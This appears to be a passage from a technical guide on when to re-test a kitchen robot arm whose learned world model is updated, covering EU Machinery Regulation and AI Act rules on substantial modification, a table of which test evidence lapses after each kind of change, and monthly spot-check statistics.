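The simplest way to handle a robot that could keep learning is to freeze the version in use. The arm can still record data every day, but the developer trains the next version elsewhere and installs it only after testing. Nightly updates would be impractical because the 3,000-trial test takes 50 hours.

The law sets a high threshold for what counts as a major change. Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market or in use, that meets all of these conditions:

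- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, except for a non-professional who modifies a machine for their own use. If the canteen's owner retrains the arm to carry open pans, and this requires a new light curtain and changes to the safety controls, the owner has to assess the arm as if they had built it. An update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, even if it changes every prediction. Neither is an unplanned update that doubles the error rate but requires no new guards.

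The legal definition is therefore a poor guide to when tests need repeating. The manufacturer must still keep the machine in conformity and, under the EU's standard procedure for examining a design, tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity. The official guide will cover substantial modification, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from the construction equipment industry. The AI Act instead defines a substantial modification by whether it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. It exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the first assessment.

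Specifying updates in advance is good practice whatever the law requires. The plan for the kitchen arm could set the permitted data sources, the tests and the pass marks before anyone has seen the new model.

### Which tests to repeat

What an update invalidates depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained world model | All prediction tests, the error bound, the monitor's thresholds and tests | Braking, contact force and clearance calculations |
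| New planner or search settings | Planner-chosen trials and the error bound | Replay tests with recorded actions |
| New camera or gripper | Prediction and monitor tests, and any force or stopping tests it affects | Records of the objects' physical properties |
| Higher speed limit | Clearance, braking, planner-chosen trials and tests with volunteers | Replay tests at the old speeds |
| One more object on the list | The claim that the certificate covers every object in use | Results for the other objects, if the model and planner stay the same |
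| New monitor threshold | Missed and false alarm rates, and any prediction tests in which alarms changed the arm's actions | Replay tests of the model |

A developer can reject bad updates with little effort before starting the full test. The new model can predict the outcomes of the 3,000 recorded trials, and any error above 50 mm is a reason to investigate. It can also make predictions in the canteen while the old version controls the arm. Neither check can replace new trials, because the old version chose all the actions. The assessor also has to replace any novel objects that appear in the new training data.

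Evidence can also become outdated even if nobody updates the system, because equipment wears and people's habits change. Notified bodies limit design certificates to five years. That may suit a guard or a relay, but it is too long to leave a world model unchecked.

The developer could run 300 fresh trials each month, which would take about five hours. If the miss rate had risen to 1%, the check would have a 95% chance of producing at least one miss. A model that still misses 1 time in 1,000 would also produce at least one miss in about 26% of checks. A single miss should therefore lead to a larger test, with the arm slowed down or kept away from people until the results are in.
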